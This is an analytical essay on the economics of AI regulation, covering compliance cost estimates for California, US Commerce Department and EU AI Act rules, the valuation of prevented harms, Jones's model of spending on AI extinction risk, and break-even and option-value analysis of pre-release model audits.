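The article's figures must be wrong. Discounting makes future costs smaller, so the present value cannot exceed the plain sum. Even at the higher estimate, the risk assessments cost $207 million in one year and $62 million in each of the other nine, or $765 million in total before discounting. The article's totals for these two parts of the package are also more than double the agency's ten-year figure for the entire package, $9.7 billion. The discount rate hardly matters, because so much of the cost comes early. At 7%, the risk assessments still cost $0.38–0.57 billion.

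Rinehart's reasons for thinking the official figures are too low are more convincing than his totals. The rule might have covered every business, and an average of three scenarios can obscure the cost of that outcome. Many small companies would hire consultants, who charge about $148 an hour according to a website that collects contract rates. At that price, a 120-hour risk assessment costs $17,760 instead of $6,768. These reasons justify doubling or tripling an estimate, but nowhere near a tenfold increase.

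So the mistake in the growth rates made the rule look much better than it was, while a mistake of about the same size in the present values made it look much worse.

### Asking chatbots for the hours

The hours are the hardest input to check because companies rarely record how long they spend on a particular rule. Rinehart tried a new source, instructing ChatGPT, Claude and Grok each to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours for the two California provisions and for a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed.

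| First-year hours per company | Official | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | 120 | 90–250 | 400–580 |
| Automated decisions | 240–360 | 80–300 | 450–730 |
| Commerce Department reports | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concludes that the official estimates are systematically too low. The table only partly supports this. ChatGPT's range for automated decisions starts well below the official one, and only Claude was far above the official estimate for the Commerce rule. The chatbots agreed more about later years, mostly giving higher figures than the officials did.

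The chatbots may also have been estimating something else. The official figure of 120 hours excludes work that existing law already requires. A chatbot that bases its estimate on what a risk assessment involves will naturally include the whole job, which Behnke and colleagues also thought would take months. Its estimate could be accurate without showing whether 120 hours is too low.

The three chatbots' answers are not independent, because the chatbots learned from much of the same text. Rinehart took the idea for the compliance test from Park and colleagues (2024), who gave language models long interviews with 1,052 people and measured how well the models reproduced those people's answers. The compliance test had no interviews with companies and no true answers to check the chatbots against. The better models released since then would have the same problem. A useful test would ask a chatbot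 about an older rule for which companies had kept timesheets.

The article then converts the chatbots' hours into dollars and repeats the tenfold error. Using the hours from Claude and Grok, it reports a cost of $47–74 billion for risk assessments, but the inputs give about $4.7–7.4 billion. It describes the chatbot total as ten times the official cost. Part of that gap exists because the chatbot total covers all 52,326 businesses, while the official total covers an average of about 30,500. For the same number of businesses, the chatbots' figure is about six times the official one.

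### Five thousand hours for the Commerce Department

The Commerce Department's rule, proposed under President Biden, would have required companies to report every three months on very large AI models and computing clusters, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. The department estimated that compliance would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and it expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 of them. The table's figure of 333 hours per company assumes 15 companies, and the figure would rise to 1,000 hours if only five were covered.

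The department did not convert the hours into dollars. At the wage California's assessment used for lawyers, 5,000 hours would cost about $500,000 a year, or $34,000 per company. Three business groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. The head of a company that makes cryptocurrency payment systems suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company, enough to pay about three or four full-time lawyers at the same wage.

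Nobody has good evidence for either figure. Federal paperwork estimates have a poor record, according to a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. Rinehart's article reports that 76 of the 200 estimates in the review had no dollar amount. One was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

For this rule, though, even a large error would have mattered little. If the true figure were 50,000 hours, the cost would be about $5 million a year across the industry. By comparison, *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier 2026) notes that training a single model at the proposed threshold cost roughly $100 million in 2023. The companies had more reason to worry about how the government would use their reports than about the time spent writing them.

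### The €31 billion dispute

In Europe, the argument over compliance costs began with a study that CEPS, a Brussels think tank, did with two consultancies for the European Commission's assessment of the AI Act. They estimated that complying with the rules for high-risk systems could add up to 17% to what a company invests in such a system.

In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that usually opposes strict technology rules, published a far larger estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* predicted that the cost would reach €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20%. CEPS replied that September in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), which suggests that the center had probably multiplied the 17% by a high forecast of all AI investment in Europe. If so, the forecast was about €182 billion, since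 €31 billion is 17% of that.

CEPS objected to the €31 billion estimate for two reasons. First, the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, which its study assumed to be 10% of the total and the Commission expected to be between 5% and 15%. Correcting this alone reduces the estimate to about €3 billion over five years. Second, the 17% was the cost for a company that didn't already meet any of the requirements. Most companies already check, for instance, that their systems are reasonably accurate, since customers wouldn't buy them otherwise, so their extra cost would be lower.

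Mueller also wrote that more than a third of the economy outside finance, measured by value, would count as high-risk. But the draft law covered only particular uses within a sector. In education, it covered software that grades students or decides who gets a place, but not a program that plans the school timetable.

A similar mistake affected the estimated cost for a single company. Mueller warned that a small or mid-sized firm could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product. CEPS had estimated that a quality management system, a company's written procedures for keeping its products up to standard, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain. The highest set-up cost plus one year of maintenance comes to €401,400. But a firm that already has such a system, as makers of medical devices must, would not pay the full cost again, and a firm that builds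 a second AI product can use the system it set up for the first.

CEPS was defending its own study, but on these points it was right. The study's weakness is its assumption that 10% of systems would be high-risk, made when the market barely existed. CEPS accepted that other researchers could reasonably challenge this figure. If 20% of systems turned out to be high-risk, the total would double but still be far below €31 billion.

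### The companies that build the largest models

The 2021 dispute was about businesses that make or sell particular AI products. The Commission had not assessed the later duties for general-purpose models, so The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, tried to estimate their cost just before the final negotiations. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) looked at the European Parliament's draft, the strictest version then under discussion, and concluded that compliance would cost between 0.07% and 1.34% of the investment needed to build a model.

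The calculation again multiplies people by time and pay. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, it assumes three legal or operations staff and two researchers working for three months on San Francisco salaries, at a cost of about €362,500. Outside evaluation adds €101,000, which covers experts at $3,000 a day each, fixed fees, and the developer's own support staff. Documentation and a quality management system add €360,000. The total is about €0.8 million, rising to €1.4 million for a model a hundred times larger. The developers in the audit example spend many times more than that, so the example is not a low estimate of what an audit costs.

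The percentages are so small partly because the compliance cost is divided by a very large investment. The Future Society put the investment behind the largest model at about €2 billion, as if the developer bought all the chips for that model alone, but the same chips can train and run other models for years. With O'Keefe and Frazier's figure of roughly $100 million for a training run of that size, compliance would be about 1.5% of the cost instead of 0.07%, which is still a small share.

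The estimate also omits the cost of fixing a model that fails an evaluation or delaying its release, though it includes the cost of repeating the evaluation. The Future Society used its result to call for stricter rules, "with great confidence" that they would not hinder innovation. The estimate supports a narrower claim, that the testing and paperwork in one draft of the law would have been cheap for companies this large.

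*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath 2026), from the Center for Data Innovation's parent organization, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), argues that the burden falls mainly on American companies. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, seven are American and one is European. American chatbots also receive more than 95% of Europe's chatbot traffic. This evidence shows that American companies will pay most of the compliance costs, but they also make most of the sales. It doesn't show that they pay more per customer than a European rival would.

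Nagrath does not estimate compliance costs and concentrates on fines, which can reach 7% of a company's worldwide revenue for banned practices, such as social scoring, and 3% for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. For Microsoft, with revenue of $281.7 billion in 2025, a 7% fine would be nearly $20 billion, more than the $13 billion a year it was earning from AI. But fines are transfers, not compliance costs, and a company that obeys the law does not pay them. Large fines do affect compliance costs indirectly, because a company that is unsure what the law requires may pay for more lawyers and testing than the law intended, but nobody in this dispute has measured that extra spending.

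### What companies paid in the end

All of these figures are forecasts, and governments seldom check them afterward. O'Keefe and Frazier, for example, illustrate how expensive regulation can be with California's estimate that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with its privacy law. That estimate was made in 2019, before the law took effect, in an earlier assessment of the same kind as the one with the mistaken growth rates.

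The best-known comparison of forecast and actual compliance costs is old and covers mostly environmental and workplace rules. In *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) looked at 28 rules whose costs had been estimated both before and after they took effect. The forecast of the total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. But the forecast cost per unit, such as per ton of pollution avoided, was often about right, and for ordinary rules it was too low about as often as too high, so the high totals don't by themselves justify marking down every forecast. The totals were too high largely because the rules led to less change than expected, either because some companies didn't comply or because the analysts had misjudged the baseline. In those cases the benefits were probably smaller than forecast too.

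Unexpected new technology also lowered some costs, especially where a rule let companies choose how to meet a target. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the Clean Power Plan, President Obama's limits on carbon emissions from power plants, whose costs came out far below the forecast as renewable energy got cheaper. It's an awkward example because the Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 and it never took effect. The cost of cutting emissions fell, and much of the reduction in emissions happened without the rule.

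There is no comparable record for AI rules yet. California's package is a good candidate for one because its rules have been in force since January 2026 and businesses have to report how many risk assessments they carry out. A survey of the hours spent on those assessments would directly test the 120-hour estimate.

### When AI does the paperwork

Cost forecasts for AI rules are likely to be too high if, as O'Keefe and Frazier argue, AI will do much of the compliance work itself. They call this automated compliance. AI systems could test other models for dangerous abilities, watch for security incidents, write the reports that a law requires, train employees and answer a regulator's letters. In the formula, hours would fall and software costs would replace some of the wages.

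Some costs would remain. AI agents can't physically guard a data center, and some tests need human participants because they measure what people can do with a model. Automation also can't shorten a waiting period that the law sets in months. In the audit example, automation could cut much of the $200 million, but it would not reduce the $5 billion cost of delay unless the law let a developer release its model as soon as the audit was finished.

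Cheaper compliance could also lead regulators to require more of it. If a report that used to take 300 hours takes three, a regulator may ask for one every week, or for ten times as much detail. Companies might then spend as much as before, although the regulator would learn more.

O'Keefe and Frazier want lawmakers to consider the expected fall in compliance costs when they decide when a rule should take effect. Under what they call an automatability trigger, a legislature would pass a rule now that takes effect only once AI can do the compliance work cheaply. Their sample rule would fine anyone who, without permission, exports a model that makes it much easier for an untrained person to engineer a dangerous virus or bacterium. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* suggests that the rule start one month after the Secretary of Commerce finds an automated test that companies can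 use to identify which models it covers. The test would have to be available to every company for no more than $10,000 per model, wrongly flag at most 1% of harmless models, and miss at most 1% of dangerous ones.

A trigger of this kind limits what any company pays for the test, whereas a compute threshold applies the rule only to companies that can afford it. The trigger would also give software companies a reason to build the test. The $10,000 limit doesn't cover the rule's total cost, because a company whose model failed the test would also lose its sales abroad.

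The 1% limits would be hard to verify. Measuring how many dangerous models a test misses requires a large set of models already known to be dangerous or harmless, and experts currently establish that through slow, expensive trials with people. If only 20 dangerous models were available, a test could catch every one and still have a true miss rate well above 1%. The Secretary would have to wait for more dangerous models to appear or accept weaker evidence.

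The main objection to the idea, which O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge, is that the rule must wait for a cheap test, and nothing guarantees that the test will arrive before the dangerous models it is supposed to catch. If the models come first, the rule will not be in effect when it is most needed. A legislature could reduce that risk by setting a fixed date on which the rule takes effect with or without the test. This would also give companies a known deadline for building one.

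## Putting a money value on harm prevented

Compliance costs and delay make up one side of a cost-benefit analysis. For the other side, analysts need a money value for the harm that a rule prevents. With ordinary harms, such as fraud, data breaches and discrimination, they multiply three numbers:

benefit = chance of the harm × damage if it happens × share that the rule prevents

### Fraud, data breaches and discrimination

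For a common harm, the first two numbers combine into a yearly loss that someone may already have counted. In its report on 2025, the first to cover AI separately, the FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints and nearly $893 million in losses to AI-enabled fraud, or about $40,000 per complaint, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI*. Strictly speaking, stolen money is a transfer, since the thief now has it, but analysts usually leave thieves' gains out of the total.

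Losses from AI-assisted fraud are probably higher than the FBI's figures, because victims often can't tell whether a voice or a photograph was fake. The FBI itself warned that its figures might be too low. Of the $8.6 billion lost to investment scams, it confirmed the use of AI in only $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Estimates for cyber attacks of all kinds are also rough. The UK government's *Independent research on the economic impact of cyber attacks on the UK* (2025) puts their cost at £14.7 billion a year, or 0.5% of GDP. Its separate estimate for stolen intellectual property ranges from £1 billion to £8.5 billion.

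The share of losses that a rule prevents is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe the losses that would have happened without it. While preparing California's privacy rules, the state's privacy agency, the CPPA (2024), at first simply assumed that audits and risk assessments would cut certain cybercrimes by 10%, a benefit of about $2 billion in the first year. A month later it used 12.6% instead, a figure from the IBM survey of data breaches.

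Genest and Williams searched the 59 articles in the assessment's bibliography for better evidence and found only two that dealt with whether such measures reduce successful attacks. The CPPA cites one of them, by Slapnicar and colleagues, because it found that companies with more effective audits also had more mature risk management. Genest and Williams cite the same study because it found no evidence that strong audits led to fewer successful attacks. Both readings can be right, but the calculation depends on the reduction in successful attacks, which only the second reading addresses.

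Better records would help with the first two numbers. Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, call for a standardized, independently checked system to track the harms AI causes. To learn what a rule prevents, researchers also need to compare companies that follow it with similar companies that don't. California is phasing in its cybersecurity audits, so researchers could compare breaches at companies that start early with breaches at companies that start late. But the largest companies start first, so any difference in breaches could partly reflect company size.

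It is even harder to put a money value on preventing discrimination. The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) expects its rules to reduce discrimination, but it found no reliable data for estimating the benefit in dollars, so it described the benefit only in words. Its totals therefore include a cost for the rules on automated decisions but no benefit.

More data would solve only part of the problem of valuing harm. Suppose hiring software unfairly rejects a qualified applicant. She loses the salary, but someone else gets the job and the pay, so most of her loss cancels out when an analyst adds up everyone's gains and losses. The remaining harms are a worse match between worker and job and the injury of unfair treatment, which has no market price. An analyst could follow the method correctly and still put a value close to zero on a harm that the law treats as serious.

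### The value of a statistical life

Regulators have a standard way to value deaths. The value of a statistical life is the amount that people would pay for small improvements in safety that together reduce the expected number of deaths by one. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would pay $14.2 million in total to prevent one death on average. The current official figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates every year, is also $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department points out that the name often causes misunderstanding, because the method values reductions in risk and not anyone's life as such.

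Economists estimate the value of preventing a death in two ways. American agencies mainly measure how much more employers pay for riskier work, while European agencies more often ask people what they would pay to reduce a risk. Both methods have weaknesses, since workers may not know how dangerous their jobs are and survey respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. For 2021, the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million per death prevented, but gave a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

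Agencies generally assign the same value to a life at every age. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission tried to change this in 2024 by valuing children's lives at twice the adult figure, then withdrew the policy in a notice in the Federal Register (2026). The main evidence for the higher value came from four surveys about illnesses rather than dangerous products, and some of those surveys were of parents in Milan and Orlando. The EPA's attempt in 2003 to use a lower value for people over 65 caused an outcry and also failed.

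Analysts can instead value each year of life. The economist W. Kip Viscusi's new estimates are $600,000 to $800,000 per year with a 3% discount rate, as summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Viscusi on The Value of a Statistical Life Year* (2026). Discounted at that rate, forty remaining years of life are worth roughly $14–18 million. The $10 million per life that many analysts still use is therefore on the cautious side.

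A government can also decide not to use a value it has accepted. In January 2026, Feldscher reported that the EPA would stop calculating the economic benefits to human health when it sets air pollution limits (*EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*). The evidence on deaths is far better for air pollution than for AI, so regulators may not count the lives saved by AI rules either.

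### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies the value of a statistical life to the danger that AI kills everyone. He assumes that companies will develop advanced AI and asks how much of its income a society should spend on reducing that danger.

The model has one typical person with an income *y*. She divides it between consumption, *c*, and mitigation, *x*, which is spending that reduces the risk. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years, with a probability δ(*x*) that falls as she spends more. If she survives, she enjoys the rest of her life, which is worth *V*. She chooses *x* to make this sum as large as possible:

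u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(*c*) is the satisfaction she gets from consumption, and β discounts the future slightly. At the best choice, moving one more dollar from consumption to mitigation would leave her no better off:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction she loses by consuming a dollar less. The right side is the fall in risk that the dollar buys, multiplied by the value of the life it protects. Jones then rearranges this equation, writing *s* for the share of income that goes to mitigation:

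s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when mitigation spending rises by 1%. The value of life is the value of a person's remaining years divided by one year's consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and American consumption is about $56,000 per person per year, this ratio is roughly 180.

For a quick lower bound, Jones uses figures that seem cautious: an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%.

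0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

So a country should spend at least 1.8% of its GDP on reducing the risk. In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8% by assuming ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk, but both pairs of numbers are guesses.

The full calculation also needs a curve showing how the risk responds to any amount of spending. In Jones's baseline, the risk is 1% and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was left. People in the future count for nothing. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1% to 0.67%. For the United States that would be about $4.9 trillion a year. The answer changes a great deal with the inputs:

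| Change to the baseline | Best spending each year, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger is twenty years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts, as large as the present one | 29.5% |

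Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, for instance a risk between 0% and 2% and a life valued at between $5 million and $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they aren't the odds that spending is worthwhile. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP and zero was best in only 13% of the runs.

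Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar of mitigation buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the model, this happens if the risk is very small, such as 0.1%, or if spending does little to reduce the risk, such as when it is only a fifth as effective as in the baseline.

### A problem with the units

The baseline result is inconsistent with its inputs. In the baseline, spending a full year's GDP, about $85,000 per person, reduces risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person. Even the first dollars spent, which reduce risk the most, return only about 40 cents each. With these inputs the best amount to spend is zero, yet the baseline result is to spend 15.8% of GDP for a decade.

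The error seems to come from confusing years with decades. The model counts ten years of spending in calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption in calculating the cost. Correcting this for a ten-year period is equivalent to dividing the risk by ten. The 15.8% figure is then the best spending for a risk of 10%, while the best spending is 8.3% for a risk of 5% and zero for a risk of 1%. The quick lower bound falls from 1.8% to 0.18% of GDP a year, which is still about $56 billion in the United States. Most of the 10 million runs would probably also give zero.

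In a January 2026 interview with Gilson (2026), Jones still gave an average of about 8% and said that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. The corrected model supports spending that much only for people who think the danger is well above 1%, as many experts do. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of the risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, though these estimates were not specifically for the next decade.

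Even with the right units, the model cannot show that any particular rule reduces the risk, because effectiveness is an assumption of the model. Jones ends the slides by asking what evidence there is for it. The model also treats mitigation purely as money spent, whereas most of the cost in the audit example comes from delay. In an earlier model, from 2024, Jones weighs the growth that AI could bring against the risk of extinction.

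### Break-even analysis for the audit example

When analysts can't estimate how much harm a rule prevents, they can turn the question round. Break-even analysis means working out how much harm the rule must prevent for its benefits to equal its costs. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, the audits in the audit example cover their direct cost if they reduce the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone by:

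$200 million ÷ (340 million × $10 million) ≈ 1 in 17 million

Each American would pay 59 cents a year for audits that remove a 1-in-17-million chance of dying. Adding the $5 billion cost of delay raises the price to about $15 per person, and the audits must then remove a chance of about 1 in 650,000 to justify the cost. Many people who worry about AI would easily accept either figure.

The break-even point is this low only because the disaster is so large. If the audits instead stopped poisoners whose attacks would each kill 1,000 people, a loss of $10 billion per attack, they would have to prevent one attack every fifty years to cover their direct cost of $200 million a year. To cover the delay as well, they would have to prevent about one every two years, which is possible only if attacks would happen at least that often without audits, a fairly grim assumption. If the audits prevented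 only fraud, they would have to stop 22% of the AI-enabled losses reported to the FBI to cover their direct cost. Even preventing all of those losses would not cover the cost of the delay.

Almost any rule passes if the calculation includes extinction. A rule that costs $34 billion a year would need to reduce the chance of extinction by only 1 in 100,000. One rule might require developers to publish their models so that outsiders can look for dangers, while another might ban publication so that terrorists can't use the models. Supporters of either rule could claim that it reduces the risk by 1 in 17 million, and nobody could prove them wrong. A rule might also increase the risk by that much. For example, audits give more people access to a model before its release, which could make it slightly easier to steal.

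Comparing options by their cost per unit of risk removed is more useful. The table does this for two versions of the audit and for research grants. All the risk figures are invented.

| Option | Cost per year | Yearly risk removed | Cost per 1-in-a-million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit in the month before release | $5.2 billion | 10 in a million | $520 million |
| Audit in the month after release | $200 million | 6 in a million | $33 million |
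| Grants for safety research | $200 million | 2 in a million | $100 million |

Removing a 1-in-a-million chance of everyone dying is worth $3.4 billion, so all three options easily pass a cost-benefit test. The later audit reduces risk the most per dollar. The ranking would stay the same even if all three risk estimates were ten times too high, which is useful because the estimates are poor.

The option with the best ratio is not necessarily the best choice. Holding the audit before release costs $5 billion more than holding it later and removes another 4 in a million of risk, or $1.25 billion for each one in a million. That is less than the $3.4 billion value of each, so the delay is worth it on these figures. It would not be if the earlier audit removed less than about 1.5 in a million more than the later one. A break-even test on the earlier audit alone would not show whether the delay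 is worth the extra cost.

### Three arguments about extreme risks

Economists and lawyers were making similar calculations before the current worries about AI. Richard Posner, an American judge who wrote widely on economics, argued in *Catastrophe* (2004) that governments should apply cost-benefit analysis to events that might end humanity. One of his methods, inverse cost-benefit analysis, divides what a government already spends on preventing a catastrophe by the damage the catastrophe would do. The result is the probability at which the spending would make sense. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation announced $20 million in grants for AI safety research. If that were all the government spent in a year, it would imply a risk of about 1 in 170 million.

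An official who thinks the risk is 1 in 1,000 should find that figure alarming. Posner's method reveals a mismatch between beliefs and budgets, but the mismatch may arise either because officials are neglecting the risk or because they see nothing useful to buy.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using published estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, they estimate that an American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe over the next decade, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

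That reduction would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the official range, they are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the benefit only after ten years, so they discount it at 7% a year:

$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The package passes a cost-benefit test on cautious assumptions, and about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans already alive. The benefits are over 20 times the costs if the package reduces risk by 0.5 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley think more likely, with a life valued at $11.8 million and a 3% discount rate.

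The result is much stronger for pandemics than for AI. Of the roughly $320 billion in costs that the paper itemizes, about $300 billion is for biological threats and at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance. The paper also makes a second argument for the pandemic measures, which doesn't require a forecast of extinction. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Reducing the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. AI has no comparable record, so the case for the AI spending depends on the judgment that it will work.

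Martin Weitzman, a Harvard economist, argued in 2009, in work on climate change, that analysts cannot always ignore extreme disasters. They usually can, because a disaster ten times as bad is usually so much less likely. But when people know little about how a system behaves, the probability of a disaster may fall more slowly than its size grows. Statisticians call this a fat tail. Suppose a $1 billion accident has a 1% chance, a $10 billion accident 0.5% and a $100 billion accident 0.25%. The expected losses are $10 million, $50 million and $250 million, so the rarest accident adds the most to the total. Under some assumptions the total has no limit, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

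Critics replied that losses have a limit, since a catastrophe can't destroy more than everything that exists. But the answer then depends heavily on where the analyst sets the limit and on how fast the probabilities fall as losses grow. Nobody knows either of these for AI, so Weitzman's argument offers little help in choosing between the audits and the research grants, though it is still a good reason to distrust an analysis that considers only the most likely outcomes.

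### Objections to the arithmetic

Many people object that the probabilities are made up. No one has observed human extinction, so estimates of the risk come from judgment. Shulman and Thornley concede that machine learning researchers gave implausibly different answers in one survey when the questions changed slightly. They respond that their conclusion only requires the risk to exceed some low value. That response is fair for a large package of measures, but it doesn't help much with a single AI rule, where the uncertain number is how much the rule reduces the risk. A government that rejects the audits because the risk is unknowable is still acting as though they remove less than the break-even amount.

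Another worry is that the value of a statistical life may not apply to large risks, because economists estimate it from small ones, often around 1 in 10,000. Multiplying the same value by a 1% risk gives $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person and more than most people could pay. Jones's model partly allows for this, because each further dollar of lost consumption hurts more than the last. The objection largely does not apply to the audit example, since anyone could easily afford 59 cents or even $15.

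The economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in 2015 that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't judge them one at a time. Preventing each may look worthwhile alone, but paying to prevent all of them could take too much of people's income, so it may be best to leave some risks in place. A government that used Jones's method separately for AI, pandemics and nuclear war could end up with a total bill it would not have agreed to.

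Estimates based on wages may also understate the value of preventing a disaster that would kill everyone. Workers who accept a risky job are thinking about an accident that would kill them but leave their families alive. The disaster would also kill their families and destroy everything they hoped to leave behind. People might well pay more to avoid that risk than to avoid an equal risk to themselves alone, but we can't tell from wage data how much more.

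Discounting matters if the danger is far off. If money spent on audits this year prevents a disaster fifty years from now, the break-even point moves from 1 in 17 million to about 1 in 3.9 million at a 3% discount rate, and to about 1 in 580,000 at 7%. Some philosophers think it wrong to give a life less weight because it ends later. Economists usually answer that the money could earn a return in the meantime and save more lives later. That argument works for choosing between two ways of saving lives, but is less convincing for extinction, because nobody would be left to spend the savings.

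The largest disagreement is over how much to count people who don't exist yet. Jones's baseline leaves them out, and counting just one future generation nearly doubles the optimal amount of spending. Longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, would count many more. If it would be an overwhelming loss for trillions of possible people never to live, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies almost any sacrifice today, and some people conclude that the costs of a safety rule hardly matter.

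Shulman and Thornley share the concern for the future but think this argument "overshoots". Governments that followed it would impose extreme burdens on their own citizens, most of whom have only limited concern for whether future generations exist, and no democracy could sustain that. They want governments to count the lives of present people in the standard way, which they believe would reduce the risk nearly as much. Projects that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilization, would get public money only if people alive today were willing to pay for them.

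## What delaying AI costs and what it buys

In the audit example, waiting costs users $5 billion a year, compared with $200 million for the audits themselves. To break even, the audits must cut the yearly chance of a disaster that kills everyone by about 1 in 650,000. The main benefit of waiting is more time to find out whether a model is dangerous.

### The price of a month

The $5 billion estimate applies if developers keep working on next year's models while auditors examine this year's, so that each release is only a month late. If each audit also delayed the start of work on the next model, the delays would add up. By the tenth year, new models would arrive ten months late and users would lose $50 billion a year. The audits would then have to remove a 1-in-68,000 chance of disaster to break even. Unless the training itself is dangerous, a government that wants a cheap audit should therefore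 let developers keep training during it.

The figure is too high if developers would have waited anyway. A company that already spends three weeks testing a finished model can have the auditors work during those weeks, so the rule delays release by only one week. If all eight did this, the yearly loss would be a little over $1 billion.

The figure is too low because it leaves out companies' profits, benefits to foreign users and any lives that better models save. Suppose that new models helped researchers find a treatment that saves 6,000 Americans a year. A month's delay would mean 500 more deaths, which adds $5 billion to the loss if each life is valued at $10 million. Nobody can forecast a discovery like that, but leaving it out of the estimate amounts to valuing it at zero.

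### Option value

The option value of a delay can be larger than its cost. Suppose this year's new models have a 5% chance of hiding a danger that would do $200 billion of damage, and that an audit would certainly find it. Over the first year, ignoring audit fees, the two choices are worth:

release at once: $60 billion − 5% × $200 billion = $50 billion

wait for the audit: 95% × $55 billion ≈ $52 billion

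Waiting comes out about $2 billion ahead even though users lose a month, because the developers can still decide not to release.

Changing either of two assumptions would reverse this answer. If the audit found the danger only half the time, waiting would be worth about $49 billion, less than releasing at once. Releasing at once would also be better, at about $56 billion, if developers could withdraw a dangerous model after a month, when it had done only a twelfth of its damage. The case for waiting therefore depends on people learning something from the delay and on a release being hard to undo.

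### Learning before release or after it

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that grows faster than the old one but may turn out to have harmful uses. If it does, some sectors can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to give up chatbots even after learning that they harm students. They also assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it.

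Nobody knows at first whether there will be a disaster, but each quiet year makes one less likely. In the paper's numerical example the chance starts at 20%, and it falls to about 8% after twenty quiet years and 3% after forty. A sector should switch when:

gain this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × present value of the loss

Sectors differ in how much damage they would suffer, from one to five times their output, so the safest should switch first. Using Acemoglu and Lensman's formula and inputs, the share of sectors that should have switched is:

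| Years since the start | New technology grows 0.6 points a year faster than the old | New technology grows 1.8 points a year faster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Acemoglu and Lensman find that when a new technology promises faster growth, it can be best to adopt it more slowly. Its potential damage also grows faster, and when most of its benefits lie far in the future, a short delay at the start loses little of their total value.

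That result depends heavily on the 4% discount rate. The faster technology grows by 3.8% a year, so discounting barely shrinks its future damage, and a permanent loss counts as 500 times its first year. For the slower technology the multiple is only 71. At 7%, the higher of the two federal rates, the same formula gives full adoption after about 20 years for the faster technology and 28 for the slower one. Both timetables are much shorter than at 4%, and the faster technology now reaches full adoption first. The case for gradual adoption still holds at 7%, but the claim that faster growth calls for more delay does not.

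Acemoglu and Lensman also find that without regulation, companies would usually adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but the government would need to know each sector's likely damage. A simpler policy bans the technology in the most dangerous sectors until enough years have passed without damage.

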